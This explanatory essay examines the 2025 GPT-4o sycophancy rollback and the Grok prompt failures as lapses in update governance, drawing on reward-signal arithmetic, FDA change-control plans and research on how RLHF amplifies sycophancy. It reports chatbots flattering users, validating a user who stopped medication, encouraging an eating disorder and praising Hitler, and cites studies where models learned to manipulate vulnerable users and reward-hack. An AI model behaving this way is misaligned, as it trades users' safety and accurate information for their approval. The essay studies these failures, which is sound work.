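# The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and the Grok prompt failures of 2025 as failures of update governance

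## What can change in a chatbot after launch, and what is a change envelope?

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it had made the chatbot flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. Changes to the instructions behind Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to shield Musk and Donald Trump from criticism in February of that year, to bring up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions in May, and to praise Hitler in July. Each fault came from a change to a chatbot that the public was already using, rather than from the launch of a new model. OpenAI's change was a routine update, whereas xAI described the May edit to Grok's instructions as unauthorised. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change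 to be fairly subtle.

### The layers of a deployed chatbot

When a user asks a chatbot a question, software combines the developer's standing instructions, any stored notes about the user, any relevant documents or posts, and the question into a single text. The model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, then continues that text. A developer can change the weights, the instructions, the software or the stored material.

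Changing the weights means training the model again. Developers start from a pre-trained model, which has learned to continue text by training on a large collection of writing, and turn it into an assistant by post-training. OpenAI describes two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from ideal responses written by humans or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring process rates them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make higher-rated answers more likely. OpenAI periodically repeats post-training for a model that already serves ChatGPT users, and calls the new version a "mainline update". Such an update often combines many small adjustments that OpenAI has first tested separately.

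The ratings in reinforcement learning come from reward signals. A reward signal is a score given to a model's answer during this training; thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users can supply one, for example. OpenAI combines several signals, which cover among other things whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and to users' liking. In simplified form, the total score R of an answer is

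R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is the importance that the developer gives to it. OpenAI's post discloses neither its formula nor its values, but invented numbers show why the balance matters. Suppose a blunt answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total and approval for 20%, the blunt answer wins by 0.76 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.55, and training pushes the model towards flattery although nobody has removed the accuracy signal. OpenAI's early explanation of the April fault was a shift of roughly this sort, which weakened its main safeguard against sycophancy (a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest).

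Retraining is the slowest kind of change to prepare. OpenAI counted five major GPT-4o updates focused on personality and helpfulness in the year or so after the model's launch in May 2024, or about one every two to three months. Release is much faster, and OpenAI rolled out the April 2025 update over two days. Retraining can affect any answer, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. A change intended to adjust tone can also alter the reply to someone who asks whether to stop taking a medicine.

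The system prompt is far easier to change. It contains the developer's standing instructions, written in ordinary language, which the software places before the user's message each time the model runs. Editing it requires no training, and the change takes effect as soon as the new wording is deployed. Late on Sunday, April 27, 2025, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. It began replacing the model itself on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The Grok fault in May ended within a few hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

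A prompt edit affects every conversation that uses the prompt, including those on unrelated subjects. In May 2025, Grok users received statements about "white genocide" that had no connection to their questions. Unlike retraining, a prompt edit does not affect products that run the same weights under other instructions. But an edit takes so little work that one person can easily ship it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* relayed xAI's account that whoever made the May change had bypassed the company's review process.

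Prompt assembly code combines the written instructions, retrieved posts and user text into the input the model receives. Editing it is ordinary programming, so a change ships as fast as the company releases software and affects every product that depends on the altered code. The July 2025 Grok incident began in this code. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the fault to an update to an "upstream code path" that reactivated deprecated instructions and was live for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that an outdated instruction entered the system prompt and that xAI did not blame the underlying model. The two accounts are compatible because the code determines which instructions the model receives. For the same reason, someone who reviews only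 the file where a company keeps its system prompt can miss this kind of change.

Memory and retrieval give a chatbot material that varies between conversations. Memory holds information from a user's earlier conversations, and retrieval fetches outside text, such as web pages or, for Grok, posts on X. A developer can change the rules for what the system stores or fetches. The content also changes without the developer's involvement whenever a user says something new or somebody publishes a post, and it can affect the next answer. A stored memory affects one user, while a retrieved post can affect the answer to anyone whose question brings it up. There is little evidence that this layer contributed to the April fault. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

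The effort a change takes is therefore a poor guide to its consequences. A retraining run takes a team and a series of tests, while a one-line prompt edit takes minutes, but either can alter what every user reads. A company that carefully reviews only laborious changes will release some of the most far-reaching ones without careful review.

### Tests, gates and rollbacks

Developers check a changed model in several ways before they release it to everyone. An offline evaluation tests the model on fixed datasets before users see it. For example, a developer might give it a thousand mathematics problems and count the correct answers. This measures only what somebody thought to put in the dataset. An A/B test is a trial with real users. The developer might give the changed model to one user in a hundred and compare how often that group and everyone else click thumbs-up. This measures only the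 reactions that the product records.

Neither test stops a release unless the developer has decided that a bad result will stop it. A launch gate is a check that a change must pass before it reaches users. For example, a candidate does not ship if it helps malicious users build weapons more often than a set limit allows. A test whose result only informs the decision is not a gate. In its account of the April update, OpenAI said that the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and that it had used its tests for hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception more to track progress than to block a launch.

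When a faulty change gets through, the developer can attempt a rollback, which replaces the deployed version with an earlier one, called the rollback target. OpenAI, for example, began returning GPT-4o to its previous version on 28 April. A rollback undoes the latest change, but the target may have weaknesses of its own. Rolling back a model with many users also takes time. OpenAI's rollback took 24 hours, which the company attributed to the need to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

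### The predetermined change control plan

Medical device regulators have dealt with products that change after approval for much longer than AI companies have. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally file a new marketing submission, the application for permission to sell a device, when a change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under that rule, a manufacturer that retrains its software every few months would have to file repeatedly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) outlined an alternative in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer may submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without a new submission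 for each.

FDA's current guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The National Law Review dates it to 18 August 2025, which matches a law-firm alert by Brown and Szewczyk (2025), *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. An earlier edition with the same title (FDA, 2024) appeared on 4 December 2024. It was also final guidance, as the title of FDA's January webinar on it, *Final Guidance* (2025), shows. Both editions recommend the same three components, which the 2024 text sets out in detail.

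In the first component, the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change, the reason for it, and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate. The description should also include how often updates will come, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every device will receive the same change or some will adapt to a particular hospital or patient. Typical changes include retraining on new data of the same type and adding support for another camera model. All changes must keep the device within its intended use.

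The second is the modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It covers data handling, retraining, performance evaluation and the update procedure, and it fixes the acceptance criteria in advance. These criteria are strict launch gates, because the FDA asks the manufacturer to commit in writing to recording any failure it cannot resolve and dropping the change. The manufacturer must also compare the new version with both the last modified version and the original device. Comparing it with the original guards against slow drift. If each update may lose one percentage point of accuracy against its predecessor, five updates in a row can lose five points and still pass every comparison with the previous version. The guidance's suggested questions about the update procedure include whether the manufacturer has criteria or a plan for rolling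 back an update.

The last part of the plan is the impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change individually and explains how the tests in the protocol control those risks. The manufacturer must then examine how the changes affect one another and what they do together, because two changes that look harmless when tested separately can still cause a fault in combination.

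The FDA guidance illustrates the boundary with a hypothetical patient monitor. The device analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen in intensive care and sounds an alarm when it detects the onset of physiological instability. The manufacturer's authorised plan allows retraining on more data to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the device catches, stays within a fixed margin of the original device's level. The manufacturer retrains the model, tests it as the protocol prescribes, and finds that false alarms have fallen significantly and sensitivity is within the margin. It can then ship the update without a new submission, once it has revised the labelling, informed users and documented the change.

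In a second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the same monitor, finds that the new model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this ability. The false-alarm rate and sensitivity are no worse than before, but the change falls outside the plan, which contained no such claim and no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to file a new submission. The retraining itself was of a permitted kind, so a plan that authorised "retraining" in general would have allowed a new medical function without a new submission.

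A listed change must also follow the protocol. In the webinar, the FDA said the decision depends on whether the description specifies the change and whether the manufacturer made it using the methods, and achieved the performance, that the protocol requires. In another example from the 2024 text, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings carried out a listed retraining but had to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it needed a new submission. A manufacturer also can't quietly widen its plan later, because the FDA expects that changes to the plan will generally need review.

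### From medical devices to chatbots

A change envelope is the set of changes that may ship under an advance approval, without a new full review. Its limits depend on how the approval sorts changes into update classes, which are groups defined by what a change alters and what it can affect. For the patient monitor, "Retraining on new data from the same sensors, with sensitivity held within a stated margin" is a usable class. "Improvements to the model" would not be, because a tester would have nothing to measure and almost any change would qualify.

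Neither OpenAI nor xAI operated under a predetermined change control plan in 2025. Section 515C covers medical devices, and the plan is optional even for their manufacturers. Comparing the GPT-4o and Grok updates with the FDA's model is therefore an analytical test, and a poor result does not mean that either company breached a duty. The EU's AI Act has its own provision on changes that a provider determines in advance.

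The comparison is also inexact. The patient monitor has one intended use, and two numbers measure most of what can go wrong with it. People bring almost any question to a general chatbot, and OpenAI acknowledged after the rollback that problems such as hallucination, deception and personality "aren't perfectly quantifiable today". An envelope for a chatbot would need acceptance criteria for those qualities or would have to exclude updates that can alter them.

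## How did the April 2025 update make GPT-4o sycophantic?

### What users saw

Users began posting screenshots of extravagant praise from ChatGPT almost as soon as OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. One user asked ChatGPT about a deliberately absurd business plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the plan "absolutely brilliant" in a reply that Willison (2025) reproduced. The user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had also recommended investing $30,000 in it.

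Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. These are possible signs of psychosis, yet ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the AI newsletter The Batch's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the model "glazes too much", slang for heaping on praise, as Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) reported.

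The screenshots show what the updated model could write, but not how often it did. Some of these users were testing it with invented problems, and people tend to share the most striking results. OpenAI, which could monitor usage across the whole service, provided better evidence that the change was general. It confirmed the flattery and said the model had also urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

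### The bundle and the new reward signal

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), posted on 29 April, that it wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective across a variety of tasks. This personality is the way ChatGPT answers users who have not asked for a particular style. In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they might have tipped the model into sycophancy.

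The post describes only one change in any detail, the addition of a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users haven't rated the new answers that a model writes during training, so a developer who wants to use such clicks usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to estimate how likely a user is to approve of an answer. That estimate becomes the answer's score. OpenAI did not say whether it used this method.

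User ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people click within seconds of reading an answer. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up immediately, and that rating won't change if the plan fails a year later. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This could have happened without anyone deciding to weaken it. When a developer adds a signal to a weighted total, each existing signal's share shrinks unless the developer raises its weight to compensate.

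### Why each change can pass alone

A hypothetical example shows how a bundle of changes can fail even when each change has passed on its own. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and a flattering reply scores 0.6. A developer is considering two new signals of user approval, one that predicts thumbs-up clicks and one that predicts whether the user will keep chatting. Both give the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering reply 0.9. Each new signal takes a weight of 0.2 from the primary one.

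| Signals in the total | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Honest reply's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Primary at 0.8, one approval-like signal at 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | +0.08 |
| Primary at 0.6, two approval-like signals at 0.2 each | 0.68 | 0.72 | −0.04 |

With either new signal alone, the honest reply still scores higher than the flattering one, 0.74 to 0.66. With both, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. A team that tested each change separately and checked only which reply scored higher would approve both and then ship a model trained to flatter.

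The effects of the two changes add together here. Each change cuts the honest reply's lead by 0.12. The honest reply stays ahead after one change but falls behind after both. It loses its lead once approval-like signals make up more than a third of the total. A team that recorded the size of the lead would have seen it shrink by more than half after a single change.

The example simplifies the April update. OpenAI named only one new reward signal, and the changes to memory and data may have worked differently, for instance by altering the conversations the model trained on.

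### Competing accounts of the cause

OpenAI staff first blamed the system prompt. On 28 April Aidan McLaughlin, who designs model behaviour at the company, wrote on X that it had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote. VentureBeat's *Ex OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) quoted his post. If he was right, the system prompt caused at least part of the sycophancy. OpenAI did not repeat this explanation in its two official posts. The company did reduce the sycophancy by editing the system prompt, but new instructions can also offset behaviour that comes from training, so this does not show which of the two caused it.

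The following day OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Three days later, in what it called an "early assessment", it described a combination of changes. In November 2025 the New York Times published a simpler account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the teams that examined the update found they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

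These last three accounts are compatible, since in all of them user approval had too much influence, but they imply different remedies. If OpenAI had set one weight too high, it could lower that weight and keep the rest of the update. If the changes did harm only in combination, the same thumbs signal might be harmless in one update and harmful in the next, so OpenAI would have to test all the changes in each new update together.

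It is also unclear whether the April signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was the first of its kind or an addition to an existing one. After reading OpenAI's second post, Willison was surprised that the company appeared not to have trained on the clicks in this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But in its first post, OpenAI described such feedback as a normal part of how it shapes its models.

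Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in The New York Times that these included the March version that OpenAI went back to. A signal that OpenAI introduced in April could at most have worsened sycophancy that was already present in March.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a second way that approval may have shaped the result. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions using slightly different training recipes, and the company chose from a shortlist the one that trial users preferred and came back to most often. If those users liked it partly because it flattered them, this choice would have favoured flattery again, as training had already done.

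OpenAI did not publish the data needed to decide between these explanations. In its two posts, it did not give the weights, identify the primary signal or report how much sycophancy rose. It also included no ablations, which are experiments in which developers retrain a model without one ingredient to see what that ingredient contributed. A complete set would cover all eight combinations of the three named changes, from none of the changes to all three. OpenAI had tested the changes individually, so it presumably had some of these versions, but it released no results. Its explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it against the company's data.

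### Do people reward flattery?

Researchers suspected well before 2025 that human feedback contributed to sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer. To look for a cause, the team analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they found more helpful. They had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the human choice.

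Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose, though any single feature changed the chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance. People in this dataset wanted both, which fits OpenAI's account of one signal limiting another.

Sharma and colleagues also examined the Claude 2 preference model, a reward model that Anthropic had trained partly on such choices. They had it score replies to users who held one of 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the highest-scoring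 of 4,096 attempts.

A team at Meta has since revised this account, arguing that agreement is often the right response, for example when the user is correct (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*). For three datasets of human choices, the team recorded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. In all three datasets, however, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement occurred where agreement was appropriate.

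One result within the average is directly relevant to ChatGPT. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers to their own questions. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, for which researchers recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena most resembles ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because in both cases the person judging the answer is usually the person it might flatter. However, Chatbot Arena users compare two answers rather than rating one, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these choices.

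### What training on approval does

A slight preference for agreement in the data can become a strong one in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start from a standard idealised description of such training:

new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(βr) ÷ Z

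Here r is the reply's reward, β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities of all replies add up to one. From this the paper proves that sycophancy grows exactly when sycophantic replies are over-represented among those that earn high rewards. Under light training, sycophancy grows if agreeing with a user's false belief earns a higher average reward than correcting it.

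To apply the formula to the invented replies above, suppose the model is at first equally likely to give either one and β is 10. After training on the primary signal alone, the model would flatter the user 12% of the time. Adding either approval-like signal would raise that to 31%, and adding both would raise it to 60%. With only one added, flattery would be more than twice as common, but the model would still give the honest reply most of the time. A team could detect that increase in a separate test if the test measured the rate of flattery.

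Shapira and colleagues also show that the size of the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the initial chance of a sycophantic reply. That product is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is 1%. The shift may therefore be large if the model is about as likely to praise a user's business plan as to criticise it, but will be tiny if the model almost always does a sum correctly. If GPT-4o behaved like the idealised model, the new signal would have altered its personal advice far more than its arithmetic. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

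Before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from simulated users. In one setting, the users discussed personal problems and approved of replies that encouraged harmful wishes, such as a wish to take drugs. The model learned to give that encouragement within a few rounds of training.

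The team then made only 2% of the simulated users respond this way. The model learned to recognise these users from details in the conversation and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change.

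Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour. Their experiment shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit such a weakness, but not how common the weakness is among real people. The April fault was also obvious to a great many users within days, whereas flattery aimed only at vulnerable people would have been much harder to notice.

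The closest published counterpart to OpenAI's update comes from Meta, which tested a similar signal on its own public chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers received one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3 respectively.

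| | No heart signal | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions from real users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Score on the helpfulness reward model | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart counts come from an A/B test in which each version received at least a million prompts from real users. Answers became more cheerful as the weight rose. The models also began to say goodbye more often, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The version with the highest weight sometimes said it repeatedly in the middle of a conversation. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

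Han and colleagues changed only one weight, a kind of comparison that OpenAI did not publish. Helpfulness fell even though its own weight stayed the same. Its share of the total weight dropped from 70% to 54% in the third version, and the team attributes the loss in helpfulness to the objectives sharing a limited training budget. This supports OpenAI's claim that a new approval signal can weaken an older one, but it doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's sycophancy came from this effect. Meta used a different model and hearts rather than thumbs, and the team measured tone and helpfulness but not agreement with false claims.

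Developers at Meta later decided against training directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models predicting thumbs-up clicks and continued conversations ranked chatbot versions much as the main reward model did, but that the predictions had several biases as a training target. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattering pleasantries are common, and the developers linked this bias to the sycophancy in ChatGPT. They kept the predictions as an additional score for ranking candidate answers, where they judged the risk of reward hacking to be smaller.

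Training signals that do not come from users can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had one AI model write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, including empathy and supportiveness, and another grade answers by them during training. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The team trained a small Llama model twice for each quality, once with instructions favouring it and once with instructions favouring its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models rewarded for the quality agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those rewarded for its opposite.

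The effect was modest, and the researchers had chosen qualities likely to produce it. Twenty qualities picked at random gave mixed results. But the gap had widened steadily from 0.3 points at step 10, and for supportiveness it reached 6 points. A developer could thus add a second approval-like signal without recognising it as one, as in the invented example.

### Causes outside the reward signal

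Some recent evidence challenges the idea that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on every copy, which gave nine comparisons between a model before and after it learned from human or AI preferences.

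Sycophancy rose in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models had already reached at least 92% of their later score. The fine-tuning examples outnumbered the preference data by 7 to 43 times, and the four most sycophantic datasets in each family were used for fine-tuning.

This finding is compatible with OpenAI's explanation. Yang and colleagues asked where a model's general level of sycophancy comes from, whereas OpenAI had to explain why one version was more sycophantic than the last. An approval signal could cause such a jump even if most of the underlying tendency came from earlier training. None of the three model families learned from live users' clicks. Much of their fine-tuning data also came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training, so some of their sycophancy may have come indirectly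 from that training.

The study gives a reason to examine the "fresher data" in the April update more closely. If that data included warm, validating answers for supervised fine-tuning, it could have made GPT-4o more sycophantic before any reward signal took effect. OpenAI did not say what the data contained or at which training stage it was used.

Memory is more likely to have contributed to the sycophancy than it appeared in May 2025, when OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-4o, questions designed to invite undeserved agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding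 to the match between the profile and the person asking.

The profiles were synthetic and placed in the most influential position, so ordinary use of memory may have a smaller effect. With a long conversation between the profile and the question, the increase over the baseline was about half as large or less. The experiment also compares answers with and without a profile, whereas the April update changed ChatGPT's existing memory feature in ways OpenAI did not describe. Still, the experiment shows that personal information can make a model more sycophantic without any change to its weights. A developer who tests a new version only on accounts with no stored memories would miss this effect.

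## Why did OpenAI's launch review let the update through?

OpenAI checked the April update in several ways before releasing it. The results were mostly good, except that some staff who tried the model by hand felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI described its review process in a post on 2 May 2025, and the New York Times later reconstructed part of the decision from interviews with employees.

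### The stages of the review

OpenAI listed the following checks. Frontier-risk tests and red teaming belong to the safety evaluations, but only some launches receive them.

| Check | What it covered | Could it stop a launch? | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | OpenAI did not call them blocking | Generally good |
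| Spot checks ("vibe checks") | How the model feels to an experienced tester | No, they informed the decision | Slightly off, according to some testers |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Yes, but tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress | OpenAI reported no failure |
| Frontier-risk tests | Ability to cause severe harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons | Yes, as part of the safety evaluations | OpenAI did not say whether it ran them |
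| Red teaming | Resistance to people who deliberately try to make the model misbehave | Yes, as part of the safety evaluations | OpenAI did not say whether it took place |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs clicks, choices between two answers, patterns of use | No, it informed the decision | Users seemed to like the model |

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, only the handful of candidates with the highest offline test scores for intelligence and safety went on to the A/B test. But a ranking always has top scorers, even when all the candidates share a fault that the tests don't measure.

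The offline evaluations covered personality, yet the April model did well on them. OpenAI has not published the tests, but they may have given higher scores for warmth. If they rewarded validation, as the supportiveness instructions in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment did, the model would have scored highly because of its sycophancy.

The safety evaluations mostly tested whether the model would help a malicious user hurt someone. A person who tells ChatGPT that he has stopped taking his medication is not malicious and has not asked for anything forbidden. OpenAI's tests on suicide and health came closer to this case, but the company did not say how the April model scored on them or whether a poor score would have stopped the release. If such a test consists of direct questions about medicines, a model can pass it and still praise a user for stopping his medication.

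OpenAI reserved frontier-risk tests for models that might be among the most capable in existence, and red teaming for those models and for risky new product features. A routine update to a model almost a year old probably met neither condition, although 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week by OpenAI's count. OpenAI chose which launches to test this way based on how capable or new the product was, without considering how many people a change would reach.

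In the spot checks, which had the broadest scope, experienced model designers talked to each new version and judged whether it seemed helpful, respectful and in line with the company's values. OpenAI meant the checks to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. Such a check is most useful when it disagrees with the other tests, as it did in April.

### Why the A/B test could not catch the fault

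The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI's A/B tests recorded such clicks too, among other things. OpenAI was therefore judging the model partly by the kind of reaction it had trained the model to get from users.

The overlap may have been wider than that. People involved in training GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to the model. The article, which also appeared in To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, does not say which updates OpenAI trained this way. But OpenAI also collects choices between two answers as one of the measures in its A/B tests.

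A simple sum shows why this matters. Suppose that users' approval of a model, a, depends on the quality of its answers, q, and on the pleasure of being flattered, f:

a = q + f

An update that raises answer quality (q) by 3 and leaves flattery (f) unchanged gains 3 points of approval. So does an update that lowers quality by 1 and raises flattery by 4. An A/B test that records only approval gives both the same result, and adding users only makes that result more precise. To tell the updates apart, OpenAI would have needed a measure that did not depend on the user's reaction, such as accuracy grades from people the model was not flattering.

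Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows the same problem with real users. A team that looked only at hearts would have released the version Meta trained hardest to earn them, even though it scored lowest for helpfulness.

Neither OpenAI nor the newspapers said that the company trained GPT-4o directly on return visits, so they are a partly separate measure. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the New York Times that the company tracks them because people come back to a useful product. That is a reasonable argument for most products, but people may also come back for praise, and OpenAI had reason to be careful about treating heavier use as a benefit. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who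 used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, on average. This does not prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often, but it makes a rise in daily use weak evidence that users are better off.

Users can also take longer to notice the harm from flattery than a short trial allows. Sharon Goldman, a reporter at Fortune, asked ChatGPT for feedback on outlines and received increasingly lavish praise. Goldman (2025) wrote in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that the praise felt good until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. A thumbs-up from her early in that period would have been sincere. OpenAI has not said how long its A/B test lasted.

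Aggregate ratings can also hide severe harm to a few people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025) that A/B tests and thumbs data mislead when the best result for the typical user is far from the best result on average. For example, an answer might do 99 users a little good, worth +1 each, and persuade one user to abandon a vital treatment, worth −500. The median result is +1, but the mean is −4.01. Thumbs ratings count every user equally, so this answer could get 99 approvals and one complaint, or 100 approvals if the harmed user also likes it.

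The most serious cases may be rare. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its safety team examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. The rate for GPT-4o may have been different. At 0.07%, a trial with 10,000 users on each version would include about seven such people per group. If an update doubled the rate, its group would have about 14, but chance could also produce that gap. With 100,000 users on each version, the numbers would be about 70 and 140, a difference that would be hard to miss if the company was counting. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

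### The missing sycophancy test

A direct test for sycophancy would have measured the fault without relying on users' approval. OpenAI's launch process had no such test, although sycophancy went against the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Goldman that the Spec has an entire section on sycophancy. OpenAI already had extensive evaluations for some other parts of its policy, such as privacy, disallowed content and which instructions a model should follow when they conflict.

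Critics found the gap hard to excuse because the problem was familiar. A researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One of the tests in Anthropic's 2023 study needed little more than a set of questions and a user who challenged the answers. Within days of the April release, VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) pointed readers to syco-bench, a new sycophancy benchmark by developer Tim Duffy. A benchmark made that quickly might be too crude to decide a launch, but even a crude test could have given OpenAI's uneasy testers results to report along with their impressions.

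Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". In a social media post that Mowshowitz quoted, Adler read OpenAI's explanation as an admission that it had run no evaluations for sycophancy, and he hoped it would now build an evaluation for every goal in the Model Spec.

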